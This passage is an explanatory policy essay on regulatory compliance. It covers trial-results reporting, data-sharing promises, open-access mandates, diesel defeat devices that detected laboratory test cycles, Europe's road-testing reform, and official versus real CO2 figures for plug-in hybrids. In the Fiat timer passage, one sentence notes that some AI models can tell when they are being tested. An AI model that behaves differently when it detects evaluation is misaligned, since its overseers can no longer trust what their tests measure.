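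The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the database, but the member states supervise trials. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) is a reply to health groups that had complained about missing results. In it, the regulators listed email reminders, better guidance and closer monitoring of each country's figures, and promised to publish the number of trials with results by the end of 2026. They announced no new penalties but said that member states were considering further measures of their own.

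### Promises to share data

A results summary is enough for some purposes, but other scientists need the underlying data to check an analysis or combine several studies. Many journals now require a data availability statement, a short passage in the article on where the data are or how to get them. An editor can easily check that the statement is there, but no one can tell whether the authors will honour it until someone asks for the data.

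*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined 3,556 articles published by BioMed Central in January 2019, of which 3,416 (96%) contained the required data sharing statement. In 1,792 articles, the authors had said they were willing to share their data, so Gabelica's team asked them for it. Only 14% of these authors replied, and 6.8% provided the data. Some may have doubted that a request from people studying data sharing was reasonable. Even so, the statement had become a formality, much like the checklists on the sex of research subjects.

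Researchers may not share their data even when the funder that paid for it requires them to. *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing* (Couture, Blake and colleagues, 2018) examined research on the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. A public council had used money from Exxon to fund hundreds of projects, on the understanding that researchers would make their data public within a year of collecting it. The council did not name an archive for them to use.

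Between 2012 and 2014, one full-time and three part-time staff tried to collect the data from 315 projects funded up to 2010. They searched for the researchers, wrote to or phoned them, and offered to format and document the data themselves. They obtained data from 81 projects (26%), and only 60 of these came with enough documentation to archive. For the 234 projects that yielded no data, they recorded what had gone wrong.

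| Why the team obtained no data | Projects | Share of the 234 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher replied, then stopped responding | 116 | 50% |
| No contact details, or no reply | 82 | 35% |
| The data no longer existed | 17 | 7% |
| The data were not in digital form | 10 | 4% |
| The researcher refused | 4 | 2% |
| The researcher asked for money | 3 | 1% |

The council had put its requirement into formal language in 1994, but the written rule had no visible benefit when nobody followed it up for years. Recovery was 24% for projects completed after the change, and the formal policy was associated with slightly worse results in the statistical model. Couture and colleagues think other factors probably explain this association, since a written rule is unlikely to make researchers less willing to share.

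### Privacy and cost

Privacy law can't explain much of the failure here, though it does hinder the sharing of some medical data, because removing names may not be enough to hide a patient's identity. A summary of trial results gives totals for groups of participants and contains no individual records. The authors whom Gabelica and colleagues contacted had already offered to share, and could have mentioned a legal restriction in their statement instead. In Alaska, most of the data concerned fish, other wildlife and the sea, and all of it was legally public. Social science projects there had a recovery rate of only 10%, which may reflect worries about confidentiality, but there were few such projects.

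The effort and risk of sharing data are harder to dismiss as reasons why scientists don't do it. A scientist who shares old data must find the files, work out what the columns mean and write this down for strangers. Usually the grant has run out by then, so the scientist does this work unpaid, and others get most of the benefit. Sharing can also help a competitor publish first or expose a mistake. Only three of the Alaskan researchers asked for money, and the recovery team had offered to do much of the work. But in half of the unsuccessful cases, someone replied and then stopped responding, and Couture and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why. Many of these people may have looked at the old files and decided that the job was too big.

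The best evidence on how much the work of complying matters comes from a comparison in which the task stayed roughly the same and the rules differed. Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, looked for the data behind papers that used one common method in population genetics. Some journals had no policy on archiving, some recommended it, and some required authors to deposit their data when the journal accepted the paper. Recommending archiving achieved almost nothing, but when a journal required both the deposit and a statement in the article saying where the data were, the odds of finding the data online were almost 1,000 times as high as with no policy.

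The ratio is so large mostly because authors rarely archived data without a policy, and journals that adopted strict rules may have had more willing authors. Still, preparing a genetic dataset takes similar work at any journal. Authors did that work when publication depended on it, so the effort alone doesn't explain why others didn't. Editors can also confirm that a dataset is in an archive before publishing the article, but they can't confirm in advance that an author will keep a promise to send data on request.

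### Why open-access rules do better

Open-access mandates require researchers to make their articles free to read, often by placing a copy in a public archive. For many years, most of these mandates allowed a delay of six or twelve months after publication. If timing determined whether researchers complied, we would expect them to have neglected these mandates too.

In 2005 NIH asked the scientists it funded to deposit their papers in its archive, PubMed Central, and fewer than 5% of eligible papers arrived. Congress made deposit compulsory from 2008, and compliance eventually reached about 75%. In 2013 NIH began delaying grant renewals for researchers with missing papers. The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, had also started withholding payments. *Funders punish open-access dodgers* (Van Noorden, 2014) reported that compliance then rose to 82% at NIH and from 55% to 69% at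 Wellcome, which had withheld money 63 times in a year.

*Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018) examined more than 1.3 million papers covered by the mandates of 12 funders and found about two-thirds free to read. The share was around 90% for NIH and Wellcome but only 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Some of this gap arose because medicine had a well-established archive and the social sciences did not. But the share rose at NIH and Wellcome after they began to withhold money, which suggests that enforcement also mattered.

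A funder can easily detect a missing article by comparing a list of publications with the contents of the archive. No such list exists for datasets, and an outsider may not know what a complete dataset would contain. A researcher who breaks an open-access rule also usually wants more money from the same funder, so the funder has leverage long after publication. The council in Alaska had no comparable leverage over people whose projects had finished as much as two decades earlier, and it could no longer find many of them.

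Open access is also less of a burden on the individual researcher. The article is already written, and many journals deposit it for the author. Some publishers charge thousands of dollars to make an article free, but funders such as Wellcome have often paid the fee. Sponsors must pay for reporting trial results themselves, and the law places no duty on the trial's funder. The work of sharing data usually falls to a scientist who has moved on to other projects.

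## Diesel exhaust limits and the move from laboratory to road tests

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in Europe, the model must be officially tested and certified, a process called type approval. American law has a similar requirement. Diesel cars and trucks passed their exhaust tests for years, but on the road many of them emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and harmful airborne particles. New diesel cars in Europe became much cleaner only after regulators started testing them on public roads in 2017.

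### How an engine computer recognises a test

In the laboratory, a technician puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed speed profile, instruments measure the exhaust, and the regulator compares the result with the legal limit. One such profile, the American city cycle, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles with frequent stops (Contag, Li and colleagues, *How They Did It*).

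The speed profile and laboratory conditions are public and the same every time. This makes the test fair, since every manufacturer faces the same one and an independent laboratory can repeat it. But manufacturers also know exactly what to prepare for. A modern engine computer constantly reads the car's speed, temperatures and pedal positions to control fuel injection and exhaust treatment, so it already has the information needed to distinguish a test from ordinary driving.

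A defeat device is software or hardware that weakens a car's emission controls outside test conditions. Contag and colleagues describe one part that monitors whether the car could be on a test and another that changes how the engine runs if it couldn't be. The monitor can be crude if it errs only towards detecting a test, because a car that stays in clean mode too long on the road loses a little performance, while one that leaves clean mode in the laboratory fails the test. The software therefore keeps the car in clean mode until something rules out a test. In the early 1990s, technicians tested cars with the air conditioning off, so General Motors had its Cadillacs switch to a richer fuel mixture when the driver turned it on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide above the limit, and the company paid an $11 million fine.

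Volkswagen's device was far more elaborate. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil, and put the car in clean mode if they fell within ranges so wide that almost any start qualified. It then tracked the time elapsed and the distance travelled. For each of up to seven official test cycles, it stored upper and lower bounds on the distance a car should have covered by each moment. A car on a motorway, for example, soon goes too far for a city cycle, while one in a traffic jam falls behind a motorway cycle. Once the car was outside the bounds of every stored cycle, the software switched to road mode. The American regulator's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, also lists the position of the steering wheel as an input, since the wheel hardly moves when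 a car is on rollers.

Fiat Chrysler used a timer in the Fiat 500X. After the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the software cleaned the NOx-trapping catalyst less often. The European laboratory test lasted just under 20 minutes, so it ended before this change took effect. The company had stated in 2016 that its diesels could not detect a laboratory test, but a timer works without detecting one. Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, although their developers did not program them to.

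### The truck engines of the 1990s

Coglianese and Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017) recounts how American regulators faced this problem long before Volkswagen. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited NOx from heavy truck engines to 4.0 grams per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of work. At that limit, a loaded 18-wheeler on the highway emits about two pounds of NOx an hour. Manufacturers tested a representative engine, without the truck, on a cycle that simulated city driving.

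Vehicles had to pass the test, and the Clean Air Act also banned defeat devices, which the regulations defined as anything that weakens emission controls in conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet. Manufacturers had to describe any feature that changed an engine's emissions in real driving, to help EPA find these devices.

EPA alleged that from 1987 to 1998 manufacturers sold engines whose computers changed the timing of fuel injection on the highway, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*. EPA said the change saved fuel but raised NOx to two or three times the limit, and that the official test did not reveal it because the timing stayed the same during the test. EPA counted 1.3 million such engines from seven companies. Coglianese and Nash, summarising their research in *The Challenges of Performance-Based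 Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of NOx and write that it may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

The companies settled in October 1998. EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement* puts the penalty at $83.4 million, the largest civil penalty for an environmental violation at the time, and the companies' total spending at more than $1 billion. They did not admit liability, and Detroit Diesel's consent decree with EPA records that the company denied the violations. But if they had fought and EPA had refused to certify their engines, their assembly lines would have stopped at once.

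Under the settlement, the manufacturers had to meet a stricter NOx limit by October 2002, 15 months before it would otherwise have applied. They also had to pass a test at steady speeds typical of highway driving, keep emissions under a ceiling across a wide range of operating conditions, and test engines already in use.

### Enforcement or rulemaking by lawsuit

Critics of the settlement say the engines passed EPA's test as written, and that EPA used a lawsuit to impose rules it should have made in public. *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004) makes this case at length. Caterpillar, one of the defendants, partly funded their work. According to the manufacturers, the numerical limit applied only under the conditions of the official test. An article from the Independent Institute, a think tank, mocks the idea that a company could "defeat" a standard by meeting it exactly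 on the regulator's own test.

Morriss and colleagues also present evidence that EPA staff had known about the practice for years. In 1991 Mercedes-Benz showed the agency data on a competitor's engine whose timing changed once it had run for longer than the official test. The same year, a programmer told EPA that he had been hired to write defeat-device code for Detroit Diesel. EPA officials said they discovered the problem only in 1997. Morriss and colleagues find this implausible and argue that EPA could have changed its test at any time. To do so, it would have had to invite public comment, give manufacturers several years' notice and explain what was wrong with the old test, but by settling it got the new tests without taking any of these steps.

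*Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms*, a reply to a later book that makes the same argument, contends that the lawsuit was an enforcement action, as it appeared to be. It argues that such an action should be judged by how well it punishes violators, deters others and reduces the harm, and that the critics misunderstand how EPA chooses its cases.

The critics are persuasive that EPA was slow, but less persuasive that the manufacturers were innocent. Long-distance truck drivers can plainly expect to drive on highways, so the ban on defeat devices applied there even if the numerical limit arguably did not. Morriss and colleagues themselves quote a 1972 memo in which EPA considered devices illegal if they were meant to "beat the test", and they report that manufacturers had programmed engines to detect the test cycle. No court decided the question, but EPA was most likely enforcing a real prohibition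 after letting its test become obsolete. It later fixed part of the problem through ordinary rulemaking, with a regulation on testing truck engines in use, *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005).

### What it costs to control NOx

In 2002 Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the court to postpone the stricter limit because meeting it cost much more than they had expected. EPA then estimated that bringing the existing engines from the 6.0 grams they emitted in practice down to the new limit of 2.5 grams would cost $8,943 per engine. Of this, $3,620 was for fuel, since the cleaner engines would burn 2.5% more over their lifetime. Cummins, a competitor that had invested in meeting the deadline, told the court that a delay would put it at a severe disadvantage. The court refused to postpone the limit.

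Diesel cars involve similar compromises. Contag and colleagues explain that a car can reduce NOx by feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine, but this produces more soot, which clogs the particle filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, not the required 120,000. Another option is a catalyst that stores NOx, but the engine must burn extra fuel at least every few minutes to clean it. Injecting urea into the exhaust (selective catalytic reduction) works better than the storage catalyst, but it requires more equipment and a tank that the owner has to refill.

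*On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2012 estimate that a full set of exhaust equipment for a diesel car cost between €1,300 and €1,750. Buyers notice the price, the fuel consumption and the exhaust-fluid refills, but they can't see NOx, which mostly harms other people. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work on one goal made another harder to achieve. Unlike in the model, manufacturers could use software to meet the NOx limit only during tests.

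### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 model year 2009 to 2016 diesel cars with defeat devices in the United States. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says that the smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving and the larger ones up to nine times. EPA did not discover the excess emissions through its own testing. Coglianese recalls in The Regulatory Review that a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

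The penalties were much larger than those for the truck engines. Volkswagen agreed to a $14.7 billion settlement in 2016. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a further $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. A week after making the accusation public, EPA had announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices.

Coglianese and Nash argue that EPA could have anticipated the scandal, because Volkswagen did what the truck manufacturers had done two decades earlier. More generally, they argue that when performance standards let firms choose their own method, firms may look for cheaper ways to pass the test instead of cheaper ways to reduce pollution. They would keep such standards but have regulators continually look for evasion. That is a lot to ask of an agency that apparently did not act for six years on warnings about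 trucks. The European experience suggests that regulators can do less of this searching if they choose a test that is harder to recognise.

### Why European emissions did not follow the limits

European emission limits for cars have tightened in stages known as Euro 1 to Euro 6. Euro 1, from 1992, allowed diesel cars 0.97 grams per kilometre of NOx and unburnt fuel combined. Euro 5, from 2009, allowed 0.18 grams of NOx, so the limit fell by roughly a factor of five, but emissions on the road barely changed. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) even reports that NOx from successive generations of diesel cars rose for a long time, and that every manufacturer was implicated.

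In 2017, Ježek Brecelj and colleagues measured NOx from diesel cars on Slovenian roads and compared it with the limit each car was built to meet, from Euro 3 to early Euro 6. The cleanest quarter of cars had improved as the limits tightened, but the typical car and the dirtiest quarter did not improve significantly.

European law prohibited defeat devices in almost the same words as American law, but it did less to help anyone find them. ICCT (2016), a briefing from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, points out that manufacturers applying for an American certificate must list every device that alters emission controls and justify each one. European law differed on this duty to disclose and on the penalties. A dishonest company can leave a device off the list, as Volkswagen did in the United States, but the omission is itself a violation.

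National authorities also had little reason to look harder. A manufacturer could apply for type approval in any EU country, and that approval was valid in all of them. An authority that asked difficult questions could lose business to a less strict one in another country, or hurt a carmaker that employed many people in its own country, while most of the benefit of cleaner air would go to people elsewhere. Officials who approved the cars were also following the rules, since the cars passed the prescribed test.

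Even after the scandal, some governments searched too narrowly for defeat devices. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* criticises British investigators for concentrating on devices that worked exactly like Volkswagen's. Other manufacturers could have used different signals, such as a temperature outside the laboratory test's range. Manufacturers defended some of these devices as necessary to protect the engine. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected most such defences and allowed only devices that prevent immediate damage that would make driving dangerous.

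After the court's rulings, ICCT re-examined government tests of diesel cars made before road testing began. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues summarise the results, which cover about 1,400 tests. Depending on how one counts, 77% to 100% showed "suspicious" NOx levels and 40% to 75% showed "extreme" ones, which ICCT considers almost certain evidence of a prohibited device. ICCT set these thresholds itself, so the figures are not proof against any particular manufacturer. But even the lower figures show that Volkswagen was not an exception.

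### Testing on public roads

Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test as well as the laboratory test. Technicians attach a portable measuring instrument to the exhaust and drive for about 90 minutes on ordinary roads. The trip must include set shares of city, country and motorway driving and stay within limits on temperature, hill climbing and driving style. No two trips are the same, so software can't recognise the test by matching the car's speed to a stored profile.

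The laboratory NOx limit stayed at 80 milligrams per kilometre for all Euro 6 diesel cars. On the road, the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. It lowered the multiple to 1.43 for new models from 2020, and to 1.1 from 2023. The extra allowance covered measurement error in portable instruments and gave manufacturers time to adapt.

The EU also changed what happens after approval. Since 2019, authorities have had to check cars already in use, including on the road, until they are five years old or have covered 100,000 kilometres. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car, so it can act when a national authority is lenient. These rules do not limit carbon dioxide emissions on the road, and the official carbon dioxide figures still come from laboratory tests.

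A manufacturer could still write software that weakens emission controls outside the conditions the road test allows, such as in extreme cold. But the test now covers much more of normal driving, so even a car that limits its emissions only under test conditions will do so most of the time.

### Measurements in Slovenia and Milan

Ježek Brecelj and colleagues measured emissions from 118 vehicles in 2011, about 405 in 2017 and 256 in 2023 by following them in a car fitted with instruments. They compared the rise in NOx behind each vehicle with the rise in carbon dioxide, which shows how much fuel the engine is burning. They used number plates to look up the model's age and emission standard.

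Diesel cars approved under the road-testing rules emitted 86% less NOx than those approved just before. Typical emissions fell from 7.1 grams per kilogram of fuel to about 0.9 for the newest group. For a car that burns 5 litres per 100 kilometres, that means roughly 300 milligrams per kilometre fell to 38, or from almost four times the limit to less than half of it. The newest diesel cars emitted about as little NOx as petrol cars, or less.

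This comparison is unusually informative because both groups faced the same limit but different tests. However, it doesn't show that the road test caused the whole improvement. The same reform introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle, the scandal had made cheating riskier, and the road-tested cars were newer, so their equipment had had less time to wear out. The samples were also small, with 122 diesel cars and light vans of all ages in 2023, and the researchers followed each vehicle for an average of 90 seconds. But an earlier roadside study that they cite found a fall from about 7.5 to 2.0 grams per kilogram, or 73%, so the improvement is clearly large, though its exact size is uncertain.

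Trucks had already been using urea injection to meet their own Euro VI standard since about 2012. By 2023, the typical goods vehicle in the Slovenian sample emitted less NOx per kilogram of fuel than the typical diesel car. Carmakers could have used the same method earlier, at a cost. The road test gave them a reason to make it work outside the laboratory.

*Highly Disaggregated Particulate and Gaseous Vehicle Emission Factors and Ambient Concentration Apportionment* (Farren, Knoll and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample. In autumn 2021 the researchers placed instruments beside a street in Milan and recorded 27,574 vehicle passes. The exhaust plumes of successive vehicles often overlap, so they used a statistical model to work out how much each type of vehicle added to the pollution at the kerb. They too found a large fall in NOx among diesel cars approved after road testing began.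 Differences between manufacturers had also narrowed. Before road testing, some had hardly improved between Euro 5 and the first Euro 6 cars.

Farren and colleagues found unusually high particle emissions from older diesel cars made by Ford, the only manufacturer they single out by name. Ford's Euro 5 cars emitted 4.0 times as many particles as the median for other manufacturers, and its early Euro 6 cars 3.1 times as many, even though all of them had particle filters. Ford's road-tested cars emitted only about a third as many particles as their competitors, but almost three times as much NOx. Farren and colleagues suggest that Ford may have reduced particle emissions in a way that increased NOx.

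The high particle counts are not evidence of cheating, because damaged filters can also cause them. Farren and colleagues cite reports that poorly designed filters developed hairline cracks, which a test on a new car would probably miss. Routine inspections used to miss them too, because inspectors measured how dark the exhaust was, and a modern diesel's exhaust looks clean even when the filter is damaged. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland began counting particles instead. In Belgian and early Dutch tests, 6.8% to 15.2% of Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels failed. Many Fords failed the German inspection, and a recall now covers more than 750,000 diesel cars worldwide.

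### Older cars and tampering

The new rules apply to new models, and many older cars remained in use. As a result, typical NOx emissions among all the diesel cars that Ježek Brecelj and colleagues measured fell only from 12.6 grams per kilogram of fuel in 2017 to 8.9 in 2023. European authorities recalled 8.5 million cars after the scandal. Volkswagen had repaired about 80% of its share by July 2018, but it would not fully guarantee that the repair caused no other problems. The early Euro 6 cars in Slovenia were somewhat cleaner in 2023 than in 2017, possibly because of the recall.

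Many cities restrict older cars by emission standard, but the standard a car was built to is a poor guide to what it emits. In Slovenia in 2023, the dirtiest tenth of diesel cars produced 29% of the NOx from diesel cars and 65% of the black carbon, a component of soot. Some of the worst vehicles were fairly new. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues would prefer that cities identify and exclude the highest emitters, whatever their age or fuel. Several of them work for a company that makes one of the instruments they used, but the uneven distribution of emissions is a good argument for measuring individual cars.

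Owners can also disable emission controls themselves. Refilling the urea tank can cost the owner of a heavy truck up to €2,700 a year, and some owners fit a device that sends the engine computer false signals to hide the missing fluid. Type approval can't prevent this, because it binds the manufacturer and the tampering happens after the sale. Roadside measurements can detect it without the owner's knowledge, but someone must then act on them. In the United States, the Justice Department has stopped bringing criminal cases over software tampering, according to Heavy Duty Trucking and a February report in National Law Review (2026). Tampering remains illegal there, and EPA and the states can still bring civil cases.

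## Official and real carbon dioxide emissions of European cars

Road testing greatly reduced NOx emissions from new European diesels. For carbon dioxide (CO2), the main greenhouse gas from cars, the EU still judges manufacturers by a laboratory figure. It has also required fuel meters in new cars since 2021, so officials can compare that figure with what cars emit on the road. Most cars emit almost a fifth more than their official figure. Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from a socket, emit about five times their official figure.

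### Fleet-average targets

Since 2009 the EU has regulated the average CO2 emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sells. No individual car has to stay below a limit, as the carmakers' association ACEA notes in *Automotive Omnibus Proposed Amendments* (2026). A manufacturer may sell large cars that burn a lot of fuel if it also sells enough small or electric ones, and battery-electric cars count as emitting no CO2.

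The blogger LeRaffl explains in *Good on Paper* (2026) that the EU-wide target for 2025 to 2029 is 93.6 grams per kilometre, with a small adjustment for each manufacturer. A manufacturer that misses its target pays €95 for each gram over it, multiplied by the number of new cars it registered that year. If it registered a million cars and missed by 5 grams, it would owe €475 million.

Regulators calculate the average from each model's result in the laboratory test for type approval. This was sensible in 2009, because every car has such a result from its first day and nobody could then collect fuel data from millions of cars in use. But governments also base car taxes and subsidies on this result, and manufacturers advertise it, so a lot of money depends on one laboratory test.

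### The old and new laboratory tests

Until 2017, official CO2 values came from a 20-minute test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Researchers at the ICCT have long compared these values with the fuel use that German drivers record on the website Spritmonitor.de. In the latest of these studies, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more than their official figure, and cars registered in 2016 about 37% more. Between 2009 and 2020, official emissions fell by 26% but real emissions fell by only 12%, so more than half of the official reduction did not occur on the road. Since the test stayed the same, manufacturers probably got better at it faster than they improved their cars.

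The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. The WLTP takes 30 minutes and includes faster driving. This better test immediately removed most of the gap. Among cars registered in 2018, the average gap was 30% against NEDC values but about 8% against WLTP values. The gap then grew again, to 12% for cars registered in 2023, although the website data suggest it stopped growing in 2024.

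### What the fuel meters show

Since 2021 all new cars with an engine have had to carry a device that records how much fuel they burn and how far they travel over their lifetime. Manufacturers must prove that the device is accurate before they can get type approval. Garages read it during repairs, and since 2023 inspectors have also read it at routine inspections if the owner agrees. Some cars send the data wirelessly, and the EU's new Euro 7 standard requires this of models approved from 29 November 2026.

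A litre of petrol always produces about the same amount of CO2. The Commission counts 22.78 grams per kilometre for each litre burned per 100 kilometres, so a car that uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres emits about 137 grams per kilometre. Software can't change this ratio, though it can change how much NOx a car emits for each litre it burns.

Díaz and colleagues analysed meter readings from about 7.8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023, after removing incomplete, implausible and duplicate records. Weighted by sales and excluding plug-in hybrids, real emissions were 18% above the official values for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. These gaps are 5 to 7 percentage points larger than those in the website data, probably because the website mostly covers private cars. Company cars, which make up about 60% of new registrations in Europe, tend to have larger gaps.

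They then estimated how much the emissions of new cars had fallen since the WLTP began.

| New cars in the EU | Official change, 2018 to 2023 | Estimated real change |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | −28% (from 147 to 106 g/km) | −15% |
| Excluding zero-emission cars | −16% (from 149 to 126 g/km) | −1% |

Almost all of the real reduction came from people buying battery-electric cars. The fleet target gave manufacturers a strong reason to sell those cars, so it probably contributed, along with subsidies and cheaper batteries. But the target did very little to make cars with engines more efficient on the road, which lawmakers may also have wanted.

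The 1% is uncertain because no car had a meter in 2018. Díaz and colleagues estimated that year's real emissions from the website, but used the meter readings, which are higher, for 2021 onwards. If the website understated emissions in 2018 by as much as it did later, the true reduction would be about 6% for cars with engines and 19% for all cars, which is still far less than the official reduction.

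The European Commission's researchers reached similar results for conventional cars. In *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), its Joint Research Centre used meter data from 7.7 million cars and estimated average real emissions of 166 grams per kilometre for petrol cars and 170 for diesels. Petrol plug-in hybrids averaged 131 grams, about 21% less than ordinary petrol cars.

The Commission's researchers compare the total real emissions of all cars with their total official emissions, while Díaz and colleagues calculate the gap for each car and then average. The choice of method changes the result by less than half a percentage point for conventional cars, but it can make a large difference for plug-in hybrids. Suppose two plug-in hybrids each emit 120 grams on the road, and their official figures are 20 and 60 grams. Their individual gaps are 500% and 100%, an average of 300%. Together they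 emit 240 grams against an official 80, a gap of 200%. This probably helps explain why Díaz and colleagues report somewhat larger gaps for plug-in hybrids than the Commission's researchers do.

### The plug-in hybrid formula

To give a plug-in hybrid one official figure, the laboratory measures its emissions in battery mode (B) and in engine mode (E). It then combines them using the utility factor (U), the share of distance that the rules assume people drive in battery mode:

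official CO2 = U × B + (1 − U) × E

A plug-in hybrid might emit no carbon dioxide on its battery and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. If the official calculation is based on 85% of the distance being driven on the battery, the car's official figure is 0.15 × 150, or 22.5 grams per kilometre. If its owner drives only 25% of the distance on the battery, it emits 0.75 × 150, or 112.5 grams per kilometre, five times as much. The whole error comes from the assumption about how people drive, so both laboratory measurements could still be accurate.

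The assumed share depends on how far the car can travel in battery mode. If that distance is d, the EU uses

U = 1 − exp(−(C₁x + C₂x² + … + C₁₀x¹⁰)), where x = d/dₙ

The ten constants C₁ to C₁₀ determine the curve's shape, and regulators choose the scaling distance dₙ. A larger dₙ gives a lower electric share. The EU originally set it at 800 km, raised it to 2,200 km in 2025 and planned to raise it again to 4,260 km. The constants, which ACEA reprints, give the following results for a car with an 80 km battery range and the same 150-gram engine.

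| Scaling distance | When it applies | Assumed electric share | Official CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 km | Before 2025 | 86% | 20 g/km |
| 2,200 km | From 2025 | 59% | 62 g/km |
| 4,260 km | Planned for models approved from 29 November 2026 | 38% | 93 g/km |

The cars that Díaz and colleagues studied got their official values under the original formula. On average, plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than those values. The gap was 323% for cars registered in 2022 and 401% for those registered in 2023, which emitted about five times the official figure. For diesel plug-in hybrids, nearly all made by Mercedes, the gap reached 736%. The campaign group Transport & Environment found a larger average gap in readings from 220,000 plug-in hybrids, which emitted 145 grams on the road and 24 in official tests, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Plug-in hybrids emit SIX TIMES more CO2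 than official EU tests claim*.

Drivers charge these cars much less often than the formula assumes. Newmobility.news reports that the ICCT also found that the engine often runs in battery mode, and that carrying both an engine and a large battery makes the car heavier.

The percentage gap has grown partly because cars with longer electric ranges get a higher assumed share, which lowers their official figure. When that figure is already small, a slight further reduction raises the percentage gap sharply. If the assumed share for the 150-gram car rose from 85% to 90% and its real emissions stayed the same, its official figure would fall from 22.5 to 15 grams and its gap would rise from 400% to 650%. The gap in grams is a better guide to the damage, and it averaged 99 grams per kilometre for cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

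### Why the meters have not closed the gap

High CO2 readings from a car's fuel meter have no consequence comparable to failing the NOx road test, because they don't yet count toward the manufacturer's target. Mercedes plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about seven times their official figure, but this didn't affect whether Mercedes met its target. Manufacturers can benefit legally from the gap between official and real emissions, without a defeat device, because the official formula produces the low figure.

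The 2019 regulation that led to the meters required the Commission to monitor the gap and to assess by 2026 whether it could use the data to adjust manufacturers' results from 2030. Before 2030, meter readings can affect targets only if officials use them to revise the formula, as they did in 2025. This process takes years, and the first readings, from cars registered in 2021, became public in 2024. Manufacturers can also lobby against each revision.

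### Is the test only for comparing cars?

Carmakers can reply that a laboratory test is meant to compare cars, and that no test can predict how much fuel each driver will use. This is partly right, because if every car emitted exactly 18% more than its official figure, buyers could still pick the cleaner of two models, and a 28% cut in official emissions would also be a 28% cut in real emissions.

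But the gap varies by manufacturer. Excluding plug-in hybrids, it averaged 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. If a Toyota and a Renault both had an official figure of 120 grams and the average gap for their make, the Toyota would emit about 131 grams on the road and the Renault 151. The official figures are even more misleading for a buyer choosing between a plug-in hybrid and an ordinary petrol car. According to the European Environment Agency (EEA), the WLTP is meant to represent real driving as well as to produce comparable results.

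ACEA has also questioned the evidence. It called the data in an earlier ICCT study "not fully representative", according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. That study relied on the German website, whose users are indeed unusual, but the official meters have since recorded a larger gap. In 2026 ACEA argued that the meter data were still too immature to justify changing the formula. This objection is weak, because the 2021 readings cover 54% of the plug-in hybrids registered that year. The ICCT's later study received funding from a climate foundation, but its data came from the manufacturers, through the EEA.

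ACEA has a better argument about responsibility, which is that manufacturers don't control how often people charge their cars. That depends on electricity prices and the availability of chargers. However, the present formula gives manufacturers credit for charging that doesn't happen, so they have little reason to encourage drivers to charge.

### Who gains and who pays

Each plug-in hybrid lowers a manufacturer's official average by more than it lowers real emissions, so the manufacturer can sell fewer battery-electric cars and still meet the target. Companies that invested heavily in battery-electric cars lose some of their advantage, much as Cummins did when its competitors wanted to postpone the NOx limit for trucks.

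Drivers pay for more fuel than the official figures led them to expect. The ICCT estimates that plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2025 will burn about 42 billion litres more than their official values imply, or about 10,000 litres per car, assuming that each travels 240,000 km. The extra CO2 comes to about 100 million tonnes, which the EU has counted as savings toward its climate targets. These totals are relative to the official values, and many of the same drivers would have burned still more fuel in an ordinary petrol car. Governments also lose tax revenue and subsidise the wrong cars when they rely on official values.

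### The 2026 freeze

The electric share was due to fall again on 29 November 2026. On 28 November, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 formula until the end of 2029 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). In February, ACEA had asked for a freeze without the range condition. The Commission said the delay would give manufacturers a chance to invest in better plug-in hybrids. The proposal would keep the official figure for the car in the table above at 62 grams instead of 93. At €95 per gram, that 31-gram difference would save almost €3,000 per car for a manufacturer that would otherwise miss its target.

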